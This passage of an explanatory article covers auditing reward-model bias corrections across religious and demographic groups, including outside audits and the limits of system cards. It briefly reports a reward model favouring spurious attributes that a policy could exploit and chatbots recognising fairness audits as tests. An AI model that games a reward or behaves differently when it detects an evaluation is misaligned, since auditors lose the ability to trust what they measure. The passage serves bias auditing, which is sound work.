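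These cases differ in whether anyone can avoid the loss. In the invented example, the harm to Hindus comes from one identifiable mistake, and the rule only delays the correction until the developer has dealt with that mistake. Lamparth and colleagues suggest also looking for a better version by applying the correction at partial strength. If a weaker version improves the answers and the full version makes them worse, the correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the feature it removes probably carried useful information.

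In Johnson County the loss was unavoidable, and somebody had to decide whether the exchange was fair. A no-harm rule is therefore better as a default than as an absolute ban. A developer who wants an exception should state who will lose, by how much, and why no other version avoids the loss. A maximum error rate for every group, as Mittelstadt and colleagues propose, would limit how much any group could lose under an exception.

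The rule also shouldn't cover every change in style. A correction may improve answers for all groups and also make them slightly more formal. Lamparth and colleagues would class that as a contaminated success, but blocking it would help nobody. The margins should apply to errors that affect people, and a change in another feature, such as formality, is a reason to look for those errors.

### What outsiders can test

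Outside researchers can do most of these steps on reward models that anyone can download. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit by Wang and colleagues of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model from the length-penalty experiment. The audit needed only the model's scores. Wang and colleagues rewrote answers to add one attribute at a time without changing their length, then compared the scores with an AI judge's preferences. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 attributes that the judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. Automated searches like this can also suggest features for the list in step 2, though a policy won't necessarily learn to exploit every bias the search finds.

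If the reward model is private, outsiders can only test the finished chatbot. They can run the same prompts on each new version and count the errors added and fixed for each group. This shows whether users are better or worse off, but not whether the reward model caused the change, because the developer may have changed the training data, the instructions or the safety filters at the same time.

Outsiders may not know when the model has changed. In *Lost in Moderation*, the auditors could list a model date for only two of the five moderation services. Chatbots may also identify an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a set of near-identical applications was for, the models described it, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% for more varied applications.

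A developer could let an outside auditor check a correction without handing over the reward model. The auditor would send prompts and answers, and the developer would return the scores from both versions of the model. Those scores would be enough for all of step 5. For step 6, the developer would also have to provide answers from the reference policy. The auditor should keep some of the items secret until after the correction so that the developer can't train on them.

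System cards, the reports that AI companies publish about their models, are another possible source. The bias and integrity evaluations in a 2026 card from Anthropic cover political even-handedness, the bias benchmark BBQ and election integrity. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the models respond to prompts about bias and integrity much as earlier models did. Because these results describe the answers of finished models, they can't show whether a reward model ranks answers less accurately for some groups. Other stages of training can hide such errors or cause similar ones.

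Companies sometimes also disclose what they reward. Anthropic has described using reinforcement learning to bring Claude's answers closer to a set of written traits, some of them about political even-handedness. Outsiders can learn from this what the reward is for, but to know how well it works for different people, they would need error counts by group before and after each correction.

### Groups and features off the list

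Even an auditor with full access can certify only what they measured. Lamparth and colleagues say that an auditor who tests a correction on a list of features can claim at most "no substitution within the measured panel". The same limit applies to groups, so a correction that passes tests for Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs may still have added errors for Jains, or for a subgroup such as Muslim women.

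Some methods depend less on a fixed list of groups. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests whether a model performs well on every subgroup above a minimum size. But it doesn't test smaller groups and, like multicalibration, can't find a group that the available data doesn't identify, so a failing subgroup may exist even if the search finds none.

The auditor can also have people read a random sample of the answers that changed, without sorting them by group first. If they find no new problems in 300 answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the changed answers have a new problem these readers would recognise. That 1% could still include every answer about a small group, and readers who know little about the group may not recognise the mistakes.
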